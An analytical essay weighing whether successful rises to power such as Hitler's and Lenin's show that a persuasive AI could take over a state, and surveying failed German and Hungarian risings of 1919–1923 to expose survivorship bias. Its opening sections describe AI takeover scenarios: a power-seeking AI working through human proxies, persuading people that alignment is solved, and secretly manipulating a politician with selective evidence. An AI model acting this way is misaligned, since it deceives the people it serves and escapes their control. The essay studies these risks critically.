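# Failed bids for power by persuasive movements, and what survivorship bias does to estimates of AI persuasion risk

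## The argument from successful movements to AI risk

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers who worry about such systems expect many of them to seek power, because more resources, more influence and freedom from being switched off would help a system achieve almost any goal. The system would not need to be malicious or conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sets out this reasoning and adds that an AI far cleverer than people might persuade them to leave it plugged in. Opinions differ on how strong the reasoning is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

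An AI system seeking power would start without soldiers, votes or territory, but it would have language. People often argue that language can be enough, because a few people have used it to gain control of a country. The usual examples are Adolf Hitler and Vladimir Lenin, who both led small parties with few resources, relied mainly on winning and organising followers, and ended up ruling a great power. An attempt of this kind is a persuasion-led bid for power. There have been a great many such bids, but most failed, and discussions of AI seldom mention the failures.

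### How persuasion could give an AI power

An AI cannot hold office, so it has to work through people who can. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, describes an AI that picks a human proxy, or more realistically several, and helps them take over a nation. Presumably the proxy would give the speeches and stand for election while the AI worked out the strategy and the messages. The post treats the power of a twentieth-century dictator as enough for the AI's purposes, since such a ruler could order his subjects to build whatever weapons and infrastructure he needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

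One reader of the post asked what an AI that still needed humans to run the economy would do with a captured government. Another replied that the AI would convince everyone that alignment was no longer a problem, speed up the deployment of robots that could run things without people, and only then take over. The proxy could also be the head of an AI company rather than a politician. The post treats these executives as the first and most obvious targets, because their companies' products write code that runs nearly everywhere and their chat services reach almost a billion people.

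Alternatively, the AI might advise people who already hold office. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI system reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. He has reason to listen, because the last time he dismissed the AI's concerns, over an infrastructure bill, his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report makes the adviser's record look poor, and constituents are sending angry emails about the issue the adviser said to ignore. Much of this traces back to the same AI, and when the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. The AI only has to move him slightly beyond what he would ordinarily believe, so it does not need the ability to convince people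 of arbitrary claims, and he trusts it mostly because it has been right before.

Human technical advisers already do a mild version of this when they overstate the threats their own field deals with or let their politics show in their advice, and democracies have coped. So the advising route seems to require an AI much better than humans at persuasion or decision-making, or one that so many officials consult that few independent voices remain.

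Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed this route in its February 2026 Risk Report under the name "decision sabotage", in which a model shapes the information that reaches important government decision-makers to further its own interests. The company judged this unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable deployed model at the time. Its strongest reason was that it had found no consistent goals in the model that would drive the many small manipulations required. It gave less weight to governments' caution in adopting new technology, and least to the chance that somebody would notice. Its reassurance therefore rested mostly on the model's apparent motives and hardly at all on officials' resistance to persuasion. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covers stronger models, still lists undermining government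 decisions among its eight pathways to catastrophe.

### The argument from precedent

Stated in steps, the historical argument runs:

1. Some people rose from almost nothing to control of a state by persuading followers and organising them.
2. An AI could be at least as persuasive, and at least as good at organising, as they were.
3. So an AI, working through people, could gain control of a state too.

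Nobody disputes the first step, and the second has gained considerable support. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarised four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics. In 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people, AI systems were better than expert humans at changing people's minds on policy issues and changing how much they might give to charity. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers artificially constrained it.

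That settles the matter for conversation in text, but the founder of a movement needs people who will pay dues for years, say, or face armed police. Readers of the LessWrong post raised similar doubts. One pointed to the cult leader Charles Manson, who bound his followers with drugs and power games that nobody could reduce to an argument, and added that the same words have different effects when different people say them. Another replied that AI systems can already produce images, video and sound, and could also find a charismatic person and convince him to help. That person would be a human proxy, so it again matters how often charismatic people with good advice win.

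*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a debate on roughly that question. Its writer's opponent held that there is mostly an efficient market for power: societies notice strange new tactics and push back, whereas a piece of software is fine one minute and hacked the next. The writer answered by pointing to Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte. An AI taking over through proxies might not be the likeliest path, but "we know it is possible because humans have done it". (Bonaparte is an awkward choice, since he was already a celebrated general with troops to call on.)

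Lenin and Hitler may just have been lucky that a war or a slump helped them to power. The post replies that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could wait too. Leninism is also largely advice on how to destabilise a stable society, and both men wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. Calculating ambition on that scale is rare in the population and much less rare among dictators, which the post treats as evidence that it works. It probably is some evidence, but a trait could multiply a person's chances of taking power a thousandfold and still leave them tiny. The post grants that most people with such ambitions fail, and suggests that an AI could get round this by backing many proxies at once.

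The Bolshevik seizure of power in October 1917 provides a more detailed version of the argument. The Bolsheviks directed the takeover of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, through a Military Revolutionary Committee, and occupied telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings. Meanwhile, their newspapers and agitators presented the takeover as the will of the workers. Rival parties failed to organise a joint response before it was over. On this reading, a small, disciplined group can displace a larger, divided one by controlling the points through which everyone else coordinates, and an AI could control more of those points while tailoring its propaganda to each listener. Such accounts are popular because people who warn of AI takeover are constantly asked how it could happen, and can answer with a date, a city and a list of buildings. But the Bolshevik example does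 not show how many other committees made similar plans and failed.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used examples from the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had some 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years.

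Better weapons and ships account for part of this. Kokotajlo, who stresses that he is not a historian, guesses that much of the rest was the conquerors' strategic and diplomatic cunning, including knowing whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking their word. For AI, he suggests picturing "humans-with-AI-advisers" against other humans, with the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers. This is quite different from mass persuasion. Cortés bargained with cities that already had warriors and a grievance against the Aztecs, and he did not need to build a party or win an election. The essay is better evidence about alliance and conquest than about rises to power like Hitler's and Lenin's.

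### Possible and likely

Writers draw two conclusions from precedents like these. The first is that a rise from very little to control of a state is possible, and a single case is enough to show this for humans. Kokotajlo stays close to this conclusion when he writes that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and that takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people sometimes think. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

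The other conclusion is that such a rise is likely, so an AI that tried would probably succeed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* starts by arguing that a rise is possible but ends close to this stronger claim. It concludes that existing political systems are unlikely to withstand a superintelligence, partly because revolutions are common and people can to some degree engineer them. Supporting that conclusion requires knowing how many people tried. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* makes the general point that stories are good for conveying a risk but bad for predicting it, because most are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are too short. Competitive forecasters tend to start with historical rates.

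Suppose a friend has founded a company and wonders whether it will ever be worth a billion dollars. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) relies on an estimate that roughly one startup in a thousand gets there. That figure is a base rate, the share of all attempts of a given kind that succeed, and it serves as a starting estimate before one knows anything about the friend's company. The past attempts used for comparison are called the reference class. The rate depends on which class one chooses, and would presumably be higher for startups that have already attracted investors than for all startups.

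Choosing a reference class is harder for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, notes that on some accounts reference classes are the best starting point for a forecast, even when they feel unintuitive. But AI with superhuman general abilities has no real precedent, so the available classes are closer to analogies.

The friend probably won't be thinking of the one-in-a-thousand figure. Famous founders come to mind more easily because failed companies left little to read about. Survivorship bias is judging chances from the cases that succeeded or lasted, while the failures are out of sight. Many people know the idea from a drawing of a bomber covered in bullet holes, though *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning* points out that the drawing dates from 2016 and that the wartime report behind it does not contain the story.

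Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. Lifchits and colleagues showed one group of participants five billion-dollar companies and, for each, a founder who had dropped out of college. A second group saw the same five companies with co-founders who had graduated. Participants then bet on either an unnamed dropout or an unnamed graduate, and stood to win a dollar if the founder they chose had built a billion-dollar company. Among participants who had acknowledged that the examples were one-sided, those shown dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those shown graduates.

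Those bets concerned what leads to success, not how often it happens, and a list of victorious revolutionaries can mislead on both. To tell whether Hitler's oratory and Lenin's discipline helped them win, one has to check whether the losers had them too. Studying only the winners skips that check, a mistake researchers call selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by their outcome. The list also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how often attempts succeed.

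### Five stages of success

Checking the movements that failed requires a definition of failure. A prophet whose thousands of believers drift away has failed differently from a party that wins a block of seats but never governs. Five stages help distinguish such cases.

| Stage | What the movement has achieved | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Winning followers | People beyond the founder's own circle join and act on its behalf | Few people listen, or many listen and do nothing |
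| 2. Surviving as an organisation | It outlasts arrests, a ban, a split or a failed prediction | Members scatter, or the group destroys itself |
| 3. Gaining seats or territory | It holds seats in an elected body, or runs a town or region | It wins too few votes for seats, or quickly loses the ground it took |
| 4. Sharing in government | Its members hold ministries or another formal share of executive power | Other parties shut it out, or bring it in and then drop it |
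| 5. Controlling the state | Officials and the security forces (the army, police and official armed auxiliaries) obey it across the country | They refuse its orders, or it loses control again within months |

Movements do not always go through the stages in this order. A small armed group that storms the ministries is trying to jump from the second stage to the fifth. An AI that advised a sitting president would not have to go through the stages at all, so failed movements are better evidence about an AI that recruits than about one that advises. The scale measures only control of the state, so a movement can fail on it and still change a country's laws or kill many people.

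The cases that follow include communist risings, putsches (sudden attempts by small armed groups to seize the government), fascist parties, demagogues, millenarian movements and religious sects that turned to violence. They deliberately vary in method and in how far each bid got, which makes it easier to see what stopped bids at each stage. They can't show how often such bids succeed, because picking failures by hand can make success look as rare as one likes, just as a list of Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte makes it look common. To estimate a success rate, researchers have to define what counts as an attempt before looking at the outcomes.

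## Communist risings in Germany and Hungary, 1919–1923

Between January 1919 and October 1923, communists and their allies made five bids for power in Germany and Hungary, modelled on the Bolsheviks' seizure of power in Russia in 1917. A committee in Berlin failed for days to direct an enormous crowd. In Budapest, a communist went from prison to running the country.

### Germany after the war

Germany's defeat in the First World War brought down the monarchy in November 1918. Workers and soldiers elected councils all over the country ("soviet" is the Russian word for council), and a government under the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert took over in Berlin. Ebert wanted an elected parliament, not a council state like Russia's. On 10 November he and General Wilhelm Groener agreed that the army command would support the government, and that the government would leave officers in charge of their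 men and resist the far left. But most of the conscripts went home, so the government also came to rely on the Freikorps, volunteer units of demobilised soldiers, young men and nationalists. Many of them despised the republic they were fighting for. Broué (1964), in *Germany 1921*, argues that the alliance of officers, Social Democrats and union leaders saved the existing order. He was a Trotskyist and unsympathetic to the Social Democrats, but the events of 1919 support his argument fairly well.

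Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) supported the war, and members who opposed it left in 1917 to form the Independent Social Democrats (USPD). The most radical of these founded the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) at the very end of 1918, a few days before the first rising.

| Attempt | Dates | Furthest point | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spartacist rising, Berlin | 5–12 January 1919 | Held several newspaper offices | 130–180 on the rebel side, 17 on the government's |
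| Bavarian council republics | 6 April–3 May 1919 | Ran Munich | More than 600 |
| Hungarian Soviet Republic | 21 March–1 August 1919 | Governed the country | Several thousand soldiers in the war with Romania; several hundred people killed by the regime |
| March Action, central Germany | 17 March–1 April 1921 | Held factories and parts of a mining district | More than 100, including 35 police |
| German October and Hamburg rising | October 1923 (Hamburg: 23–24 October) | Ministers in two regional governments; police stations in Hamburg | About 100 in Hamburg, many of them bystanders |

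### Berlin and Munich, 1919

On 4 January 1919 the government dismissed Berlin's police chief, Emil Eichhorn, an Independent who sympathised with the radicals. The Independents, a network of factory militants and the Communist Party (KPD), which had only a few thousand members, called a protest for the next day, and well over 100,000 people came. The leaders took the turnout as evidence that people would fight. That evening they heard that the Berlin garrison and a unit of revolutionary sailors were on their side, and voted by a large majority to overthrow the government.

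Huge crowds came out again on 6 January and waited for hours in the cold for instructions while a revolutionary committee of about fifty people debated. The sailors declared themselves neutral, and the garrison mostly stayed in barracks. Armed groups held several newspaper offices, including that of the SPD's *Vorwärts*, until government troops drove them out with artillery. About 3,000 Freikorps men helped put down the rising. On 15 January, Freikorps officers murdered Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg, the Communist Party's best-known leaders. Luxemburg seems to have thought the rising premature. Deadlier fighting grew out of a general strike in Berlin in March and killed between 1,200 and 3,000 people.

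Kurt Eisner, an Independent, led the Bavarian revolution, but his party won less than 3% of the vote in January 1919. A nationalist shot him in February as he was on his way to resign. In the turmoil that followed, anarchists and left-wing writers in Munich proclaimed a council republic on 6 April, with the playwright Ernst Toller as its leading figure. News from Budapest, where a soviet republic was already two weeks old, encouraged them. Munich's communists refused to join because they thought the new republic had no real support among workers.

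A week later, militia loyal to the elected premier, Johannes Hoffmann, tried to overthrow the council republic, but armed workers and soldiers beat them. The communists took this as proof that the workers would fight after all, and a new government under Eugen Leviné replaced Toller's. It recruited a Red Army of perhaps 20,000 men. But Hoffmann still controlled much of Bavaria from the north, and he asked Berlin for help. About 35,000 regular troops and Freikorps surrounded Munich. As they closed in, Red soldiers shot ten hostages. The troops took the city within days and killed several hundred people, many after the fighting was over.

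### Hungary: power without a rising

Béla Kun became a communist while he was a prisoner of war in Russia. He founded the Hungarian communist party on 24 November 1918, and by February 1919 it probably had a few tens of thousands of members, many of them unemployed former soldiers. The Social Democrats, who controlled the trade unions, had a far larger following. In late February the government arrested Kun and most of the other communist leaders after a violent demonstration.

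By March 1919 Austria-Hungary had collapsed, the old army had largely dissolved, and neighbouring states were occupying more and more Hungarian territory. On 20 March the Allies demanded a further withdrawal in the east. Mihály Károlyi's government resigned rather than accept, and the Social Democrats did not want to govern alone. The western powers had offered Hungary nothing, so the Social Democrats negotiated with the Communist leader Béla Kun in prison, hoping he could bring help from Soviet Russia. The two parties merged, and on 21 March they proclaimed a soviet republic. A Social Democrat, Sándor Garbai, became its formal head, while Kun ran foreign affairs and, in practice, most other things.

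Kun skipped most of the usual stages of a bid for power. His agitation helped by making him the obvious person to approach, but he took office because a government gave up and a much larger party invited him in. Many Hungarians who were not communists also hoped he would defend the borders.

Hungary's new Red Army advanced into Slovakia in May and June 1919, but Kun withdrew it when the Allies promised that Romanian troops would pull back in return. The Romanians did not pull back. The army's chief of staff resigned, and the government lost much of its patriotic support. It had already disappointed the peasants by nationalising the large estates instead of dividing them up, and it requisitioned food and executed opponents. An offensive against the Romanians failed in July. Neither side fielded more than 100,000 men at any point in the war. By then the union leaders wanted Kun out. He resigned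 on 1 August and fled, and Romanian troops occupied Budapest two days later. The counter-revolutionaries who took over killed at least a thousand people in reprisals.

Anyone listing successful revolutionaries in June 1919 would have included Kun alongside Lenin. Unlike nearly all failed leaders, he had gained control of a state, but he couldn't keep it.

### The March Action, 1921

By 1921 the German communists had grown from a small group into a mass party. At a congress in Halle in October 1920, the Independents voted by 237 to 156 to join the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-based organisation of communist parties. Most of those in favour then merged with the KPD. Riddell (2020), in *The Comintern's Great Turn of 1920-21*, puts the merged party's membership at about 400,000, and Birchall (2015), in *Paul Levi in Perspective*, at around 450,000. According to Broué, the party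 had 40 daily papers, organised groups in the big unions, an underground military organisation and plenty of money.

Some of the party's leaders concluded that it could act alone. Karl Radek, who handled the Comintern's relations with Germany, wrote this view into the manifesto for the merger. Paul Levi, the party's co-chairman, objected publicly that a single party could not establish workers' rule on behalf of everyone else. He resigned in February 1921, after the central committee voted 25 to 23 to condemn his stand on a split in the Italian Socialist Party.

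Kun, now a Comintern official, arrived in Germany at the beginning of March. Levi wrote to Lenin that a Comintern envoy had pressed for an immediate rising to relieve Russia, which was in great difficulty. In the version of the letter that appears in the International Communist Current's *German Revolution, xi*, the envoy counted 500,000 party members and 1,500,000 other workers, and thought this was enough to overthrow the government. (That account names the envoy as Mátyás Rákosi, another Hungarian, but the notes to the English edition of Levi's pamphlet say it was Kun.)

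On 17 March a speaker, apparently Heinrich Brandler, who had taken over from Levi, told the central committee that two to three million workers outside the party would fight under its banners, even in an offensive. Another speaker, apparently Paul Frölich, wanted the party to stop waiting for events and start creating them. Levi (1921) records these speeches in *Unser Weg. Wider den Putschismus* ("Our Way: Against Putschism"). He had reason to make his successors look foolish, but he was quoting them at length to party members who could have checked.

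The authorities moved first when Otto Hörsing, the Social Democratic governor of Prussian Saxony, announced on 16 March that police would occupy the mining district of Mansfeld, where there had been strikes and thefts and workers still had weapons from the previous year. Levi noticed that Hörsing had chosen the week before Easter, shortly before the factories would close for four days. The KPD's newspaper told workers to get hold of arms. In the mining district, Max Hoelz, a member of the KAPD, a smaller and more radical party, armed strikers and unemployed miners, who robbed banks and blew up railway lines. Other workers held the Leuna chemical plant until the authorities brought up artillery.

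On 24 March the party called a general strike across Germany, but hardly anyone joined it outside a few areas. In some places workers fought the communists instead. Communists occupied a Krupp steelworks in Rheinhausen, and the workforce fought their way in with cudgels until Belgian occupation troops separated the two sides. In Berlin the party sent unemployed men to shut down factories, and the workers inside beat them and threw them out. Broué reports that some communist officials staged attacks on themselves to make workers angry enough to join in.

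According to Levi, some days before the end, five of the party's leaders wanted to call the action off and three wanted to go on. The five gave way because they feared seeming to lack revolutionary will. One of the three argued that the action was lost in any case, and that if they carried on, they would later have to defend themselves only against the party's right wing, not its left. The party gave up at the end of March. The police had arrested thousands of people, and by Broué's count the party lost 100,000 members, including many of its trade union organisers.

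### The dispute over the March Action

Levi wrote his pamphlet on 3 and 4 April, within days of the defeat. He spent much of it counting the party's supporters. In the Prussian election of February 1921 the KPD won 1,156,000 votes, the remaining Independents 1,087,000 and the SPD 4,171,000, so fewer than one in five voters for the workers' parties had chosen the communists. Communists could have made up at most one in sixteen trade union members.

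Levi then compared Germany with Russia, using the three conditions that Lenin had said explained the Bolshevik victory: an overwhelming majority among the workers, almost half of the armed forces, and overwhelming superiority at the decisive place and time. The German communists had no majority and no influence in the army. The decisive place was Berlin, where they came third, with 112,000 votes against 197,000 for the Independents and 221,000 for the SPD. They led clearly only around Halle, and holding Halle could not bring down the state quickly. Levi wrote that anyone who tried to seize power in these circumstances was "a fool", and he called the rising the greatest "Bakuninist putsch" in history, a reference to the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin.

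The party could have done this arithmetic before the rising, since the election had taken place a month earlier.

The defenders made two main replies. Brandler said the workers had been defending themselves, since the government had provoked the fight by sending in the police. Radek (1921) argued that a party could not win the masses' trust through propaganda alone, because "only action, only a struggle" would give them confidence in their own strength. It is hard to see how this strike gave anyone confidence, though the argument would be reasonable for strikes that workers could win. Even the KAPD, whose supporters had fought at Leuna, had little praise for the larger party's leaders. Its reply to Levi, *The Path of Dr. Levi* (1921), also treated the KPD's call to arms as artificial.

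Lenin privately thought Levi was politically right "in very many respects", as he wrote on 10 June to Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Comintern (*The Third Congress of the Communist International*). He was willing to assume that Brandler was right about the provocation, but concluded that, if so, the talk of an offensive had been absurd and the party should not have called a general strike. He also asked why Brandler, who claimed that a million workers had taken part, gave no figures by region or city. But he supported Levi's expulsion from the party for a breach of discipline, and he would not accept the word "putsch" for a struggle by hundreds of thousands of workers. He called it "Not a putsch, but a mistake" and compared it with July 1917, when Bolshevik supporters in Petrograd had also come out too early.

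Six days later, according to an editors' note to one of Lenin's letters, three German delegates demanded that any resolution call the March Action a step forward and endorse Levi's expulsion. The Third Congress of the Communist International, which met in Moscow that summer, approved the expulsion and called the action "a step forward" and a heroic struggle. It found that the party's worst error had been failing to stress that the struggle was defensive. But it also told the German party that communists could not win without the support of most workers, as Levi had argued all along. Riddell notes that most of the delegates had favoured a quite different course when the congress opened.

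Levi won most of the argument, although he lost his place in the movement. The phrase "a step forward" is therefore weak evidence that the rising achieved anything, since the congress also had to keep hundreds of thousands of German members who had just risked their jobs or their lives on the party's orders. Riddell (2020), in *The Third World Congress and Its Outcome*, quotes Lenin's later remark that he had done all he could to defend Levi.

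### The abandoned October of 1923

In 1923 the German currency collapsed, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and in August a wave of strikes helped bring down the government. Leaders in Moscow decided that Germany was ready for its own October Revolution. The KPD had nearly 300,000 members by then. Brandler, again its chairman, had doubts but gave way.

The communists planned to join left-wing Social Democratic governments in Saxony and Thuringia, use their position to arm workers' militias called Proletarian Hundreds, and turn a general strike into a rising. They entered both governments in October but found few weapons. The army commander in Saxony banned the militias, and troops moved in. On 21 October Brandler asked a conference of workers' delegates in Chemnitz to back a general strike against the army. The Social Democrats refused, so he called the rising off. This time the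 leaders tested their support before the shooting started, and most of their members never had to fight.

Communists in Hamburg rose despite the cancellation, and historians still disagree about why. Early on 23 October they stormed 24 police stations in and around the city. Estimates of their number range from about 300 to 5,000, and they faced some 6,000 police officers and soldiers. Most of the city's workers did not join in, and the main fighting was over in two days. The national government then removed the Saxon premier and banned the KPD for several months. The Comintern later backed risings in other countries.

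### Why they failed

Weak organisation explains part of what happened in 1919. In Berlin, the KPD was a few days old and the committee could not tell the crowd what to do. Weak organisation explains much less about 1921, when the party had hundreds of thousands of members and a newspaper in most large cities. Levi thought discipline had made things worse, because loyal members in central Germany kept attacking on orders from leaders who had misread the situation.

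The division among workers fits more of the cases. In Germany most organised workers followed the Social Democrats, stayed at work or actively resisted. Only the Hungarian communists gained control of a state, and they did so after Hungary's Social Democrats had joined them. The communists were partly responsible for this division, since the Comintern had deliberately split socialist parties to free workers from moderate leaders. German workers did act together in March 1920, when a general strike defeated the right-wing Kapp Putsch within four days. But most of them were striking to defend the republic, and when armed workers in the Ruhr tried to go further, the army crushed them.

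Armed force also affected the outcomes. In every German case the government found enough troops, Freikorps or police to prevail, although soldiers did not always obey it. Most of the Berlin garrison stayed in barracks in January 1919, and some soldiers in Munich fought for the council republic. Given how the fighting ended in Berlin, Munich and Leuna, it is hard to accept Levi's argument that the army mattered less in Germany than it had in Russia. Lenin thought soldiers had been essential in 1917. By that autumn half of the armed forces were Bolshevik, he wrote, and "If that had not been the case we could not have been victorious." In Hungary the old government had few troops who would fight for it, and it took a foreign army to remove the new one.

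Five cases are too few to separate these two explanations. Hungary differed from Germany in both respects, with a more united left and a much weaker army. The two factors probably also reinforced each other, because many German workers regarded a Social Democratic government as their own, so it could send troops against a rising without setting off a general revolt.

Bad timing is harder to assess, because it can explain any failure. The Berlin rising came before the party was ready, and the plan for October 1923 may have come after the best moment had passed. Riddell describes revolutionary workers wondering, after the Kapp Putsch, why they had missed their best chance since 1918. Levi could show from election results that March 1921 was the wrong time, but nobody had a method for identifying the right one, and Lenin told delegates that one could not draw up "a calendar of revolution".

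The Russian example made that problem worse, because the seizure of power was the easiest part to copy. In 1917 the Bolsheviks had promised peace to soldiers in a losing war and land to millions of peasants. By 1919 Germany was no longer fighting, and as Levi pointed out, no single group there mattered as much as the peasants had in Russia. The Bolsheviks had also waited for workers' support before seizing power, which the German leaders did not do. Lenin reminded a group of delegates in July 1921 that in April 1917 his party had refused to call for the overthrow of the government, because most workers still trusted it.

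## The Kapp Putsch and the Beer Hall Putsch

Nationalists also tried to overthrow the German republic, in the Kapp Putsch in Berlin in March 1920 and the Beer Hall Putsch in Munich in November 1923. The Kapp Putsch hardly counts as a persuasion-led bid for power, since its leaders, a general and a senior official, had very little popular support and barely tried to win anyone over. It is still a useful comparison because they easily obtained several thousand experienced soldiers. Adolf Hitler had tens of thousands of followers in Munich but lacked such a force, because the army and police would not take his side.

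### Berlin, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, so the government had to dissolve the Freikorps it had used against the communists. On 29 February 1920 Gustav Noske, the Social Democratic defence minister, ordered the Ehrhardt Brigade to disband. The brigade was an elite Freikorps of about 5,000 men who wore swastikas on their helmets and despised the republic.

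General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, would not accept the order. On 10 March he went to President Ebert and demanded new elections, the survival of the brigade and command of the whole army for himself. Noske told him to resign. Lüttwitz instead asked the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, how soon he could occupy Berlin, and Ehrhardt promised to be there on the morning of 13 March. Lüttwitz alerted the civilians who were supposed to form a government only after this. Their leader, Wolfgang Kapp, was an official from East Prussia who had been planning a coup for some time but was not yet ready.

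The brigade set out late on 12 March. During the night Noske asked the senior officers of the Reichswehr, the regular army, to defend the government, and nearly all of them refused. General Hans von Seeckt reportedly told him that "Reichswehr does not fire on Reichswehr". Brecht (1966), then an official in the Chancellery, recalls in his memoir *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* that Noske was willing to ambush the rebels in a park with one company and some machine guns. The cabinet left for Dresden to avoid capture, and then for Stuttgart when the general in Dresden proved unreliable. On his way out, the government's press chief gave Brecht a call for a general strike to pass on to the newspapers.

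Brecht had about half an hour before the rebels arrived. He remembered that the revolutionary government's first decrees in 1918 had looked unconvincing without an official stamp, so he collected all the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat. Later a man came into his office with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked if he was willing to work for the Chancellor. Brecht said he already did. The man said he meant Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and walked out with the stamps.

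The main trade unions backed the strike that afternoon. Schneider (2021) puts the number of strikers at 12 million in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, a short history of the strike. By Monday 15 March trains had stopped all over Germany, nobody was delivering post or connecting telephone calls, and the newspapers had closed. Berlin had no gas, electricity or running water. The communists at first refused to defend a government they hated and joined a day late, though many of their supporters were already on strike.

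Kapp also needed officials and money. Most civil servants in the Berlin ministries refused to work for him, and the central bank would not pay his soldiers. Officials sided with him in large numbers only in the eastern provinces. He offered the union leader Carl Legien places in the new government, and when Legien refused, he threatened to have strike leaders and pickets shot. Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers in several towns, but the strike continued, and the rebels gave up on 17 March. When bystanders booed the brigade as it marched out of Berlin the next day, the soldiers fired machine guns at them and killed twelve people.

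Brecht gave equal weight to three reasons for the putsch's rapid collapse: it was a shallow venture, the workers resisted, and most of the top civil servants stayed loyal. As one of the loyal officials, he may have overrated the last. Many senior officials sympathised with Kapp and were waiting to see who would win, and so were some army units outside Berlin, as the Global Nonviolent Action Database notes. The strike probably mattered most, because it showed them within two days that Kapp would lose. Still, the central bank's refusal must have hurt a government that depended entirely on its soldiers.

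### Hitler's following in Munich

Hitler flew to Berlin to help the Kapp Putsch and arrived after Kapp had fled. He was then the main speaker of a small Munich party that had just renamed itself the National Socialist German Workers' Party, or Nazi Party. Hoser's *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei*, an entry in a historical encyclopedia of Bavaria, gives its membership as 195 at the start of 1920 and about 55,000 by November 1923. The party grew mostly through public meetings, and held 46 in Munich in the eleven months after February 1920. Hitler resigned in July 1921 because other leaders were negotiating a merger against his wishes. They needed their best speaker, so they gave him dictatorial powers over the party to get him back.

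Few founders of movements recruit this well. But Prussia banned the party in November 1922, and by autumn 1923 so had every other state except Bavaria. Bavaria's conservative rulers shared Hitler's dislike of the republic, and several senior officials there protected him.

In September 1923 the national government gave up passive resistance to the French occupation of the Ruhr. Bavaria responded by declaring a state of emergency and giving Gustav von Kahr, a former premier, almost dictatorial powers. Kahr relied on Otto von Lossow, who still led the army in Bavaria even though Berlin had dismissed him, and Hans von Seisser, who led the state police. All three wanted an authoritarian government in Berlin. But according to Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923*, Kahr wanted to help install one with emergency powers and did not intend to attack the capital.

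Hitler wanted to march on Berlin, as Benito Mussolini had marched on Rome a year earlier. He now led the Kampfbund, an alliance of paramilitary groups that included the Nazis' own SA, or "storm detachment". But these groups could not fight their way to Berlin through the regular army, so he needed Lossow and Seisser to join him or at least let him pass. By early November he feared that Kahr would act without him. Many of his armed supporters were also in financial trouble and expected him to do what he had promised.

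### Munich, 8–9 November 1923

The plotters intended to break into a meeting of Bavaria's leaders and declare both the Bavarian and national governments deposed. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, they would then make Lossow and Seisser order their men onto the streets in support. The plotters would also seize important buildings, and march on Berlin once they had secured Bavaria. The plan therefore depended almost entirely on orders that only Lossow and Seisser could give.

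On the evening of 8 November, Kahr was speaking in the Bürgerbräu beer hall to an audience that included the Bavarian premier and several ministers. Kampfbund men surrounded the building. Hitler went in, fired a shot to silence the crowd, and forced Kahr, Lossow and Seisser into a side room at gunpoint. Even so, he needed well over half an hour and the help of Erich Ludendorff, one of Germany's most famous generals of the First World War, to get their agreement.

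Seisser testified that the plotters had needed Ludendorff so that the army would not shoot. In his closing speech to the court (*Hitler's Speech at the Putsch Trial*, 1924), Hitler did not deny this and asked, "Is that a crime?" He may have hoped for a repeat of 1920, when officers refused to fire on old comrades.

The rebels occupied the former War Ministry and the army's infantry school, but they failed to take the main barracks. At about half past ten Hitler left the beer hall to deal with a clash at the engineers' barracks. While he was away, Ludendorff let Kahr, Lossow and Seisser go, apparently because he thought they had given their word of honour. At 2:55 in the morning, from an infantry barracks, the three men announced that Hitler had forced them to agree and that they opposed him. Four ministers who had not been at the beer hall proclaimed that the Bavarian government still existed,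 then left for Regensburg to stay out of the rebels' reach.

The rebels did not control communications either. History Skills' *The Beer Hall Putsch* reports that the SA captured the telegraph office, but even in that account the rebels could not keep loyal reinforcements out of the city. Lossow's officers could still issue orders and the three leaders could still disown the putsch, and by dawn it had no realistic chance of succeeding.

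Around midday on 9 November, at Ludendorff's suggestion, about 2,000 of the rebels, some of them armed, set out through the city to free the men whom troops had surrounded in the War Ministry. State police blocked their way near the Odeonsplatz, a square in the centre of Munich. Somebody fired, though nobody knows who, and the police shot back. The marchers scattered almost at once. Ziegler counts 20 dead: fifteen Kampfbund fighters, a bystander and four policemen. In *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)*, a commentary on the trial, the legal historian Koch counts only 18 killed in the exchange of fire. The other two were probably rebels who died at the War Ministry. Hitler was injured but escaped, and the police arrested him two days later.

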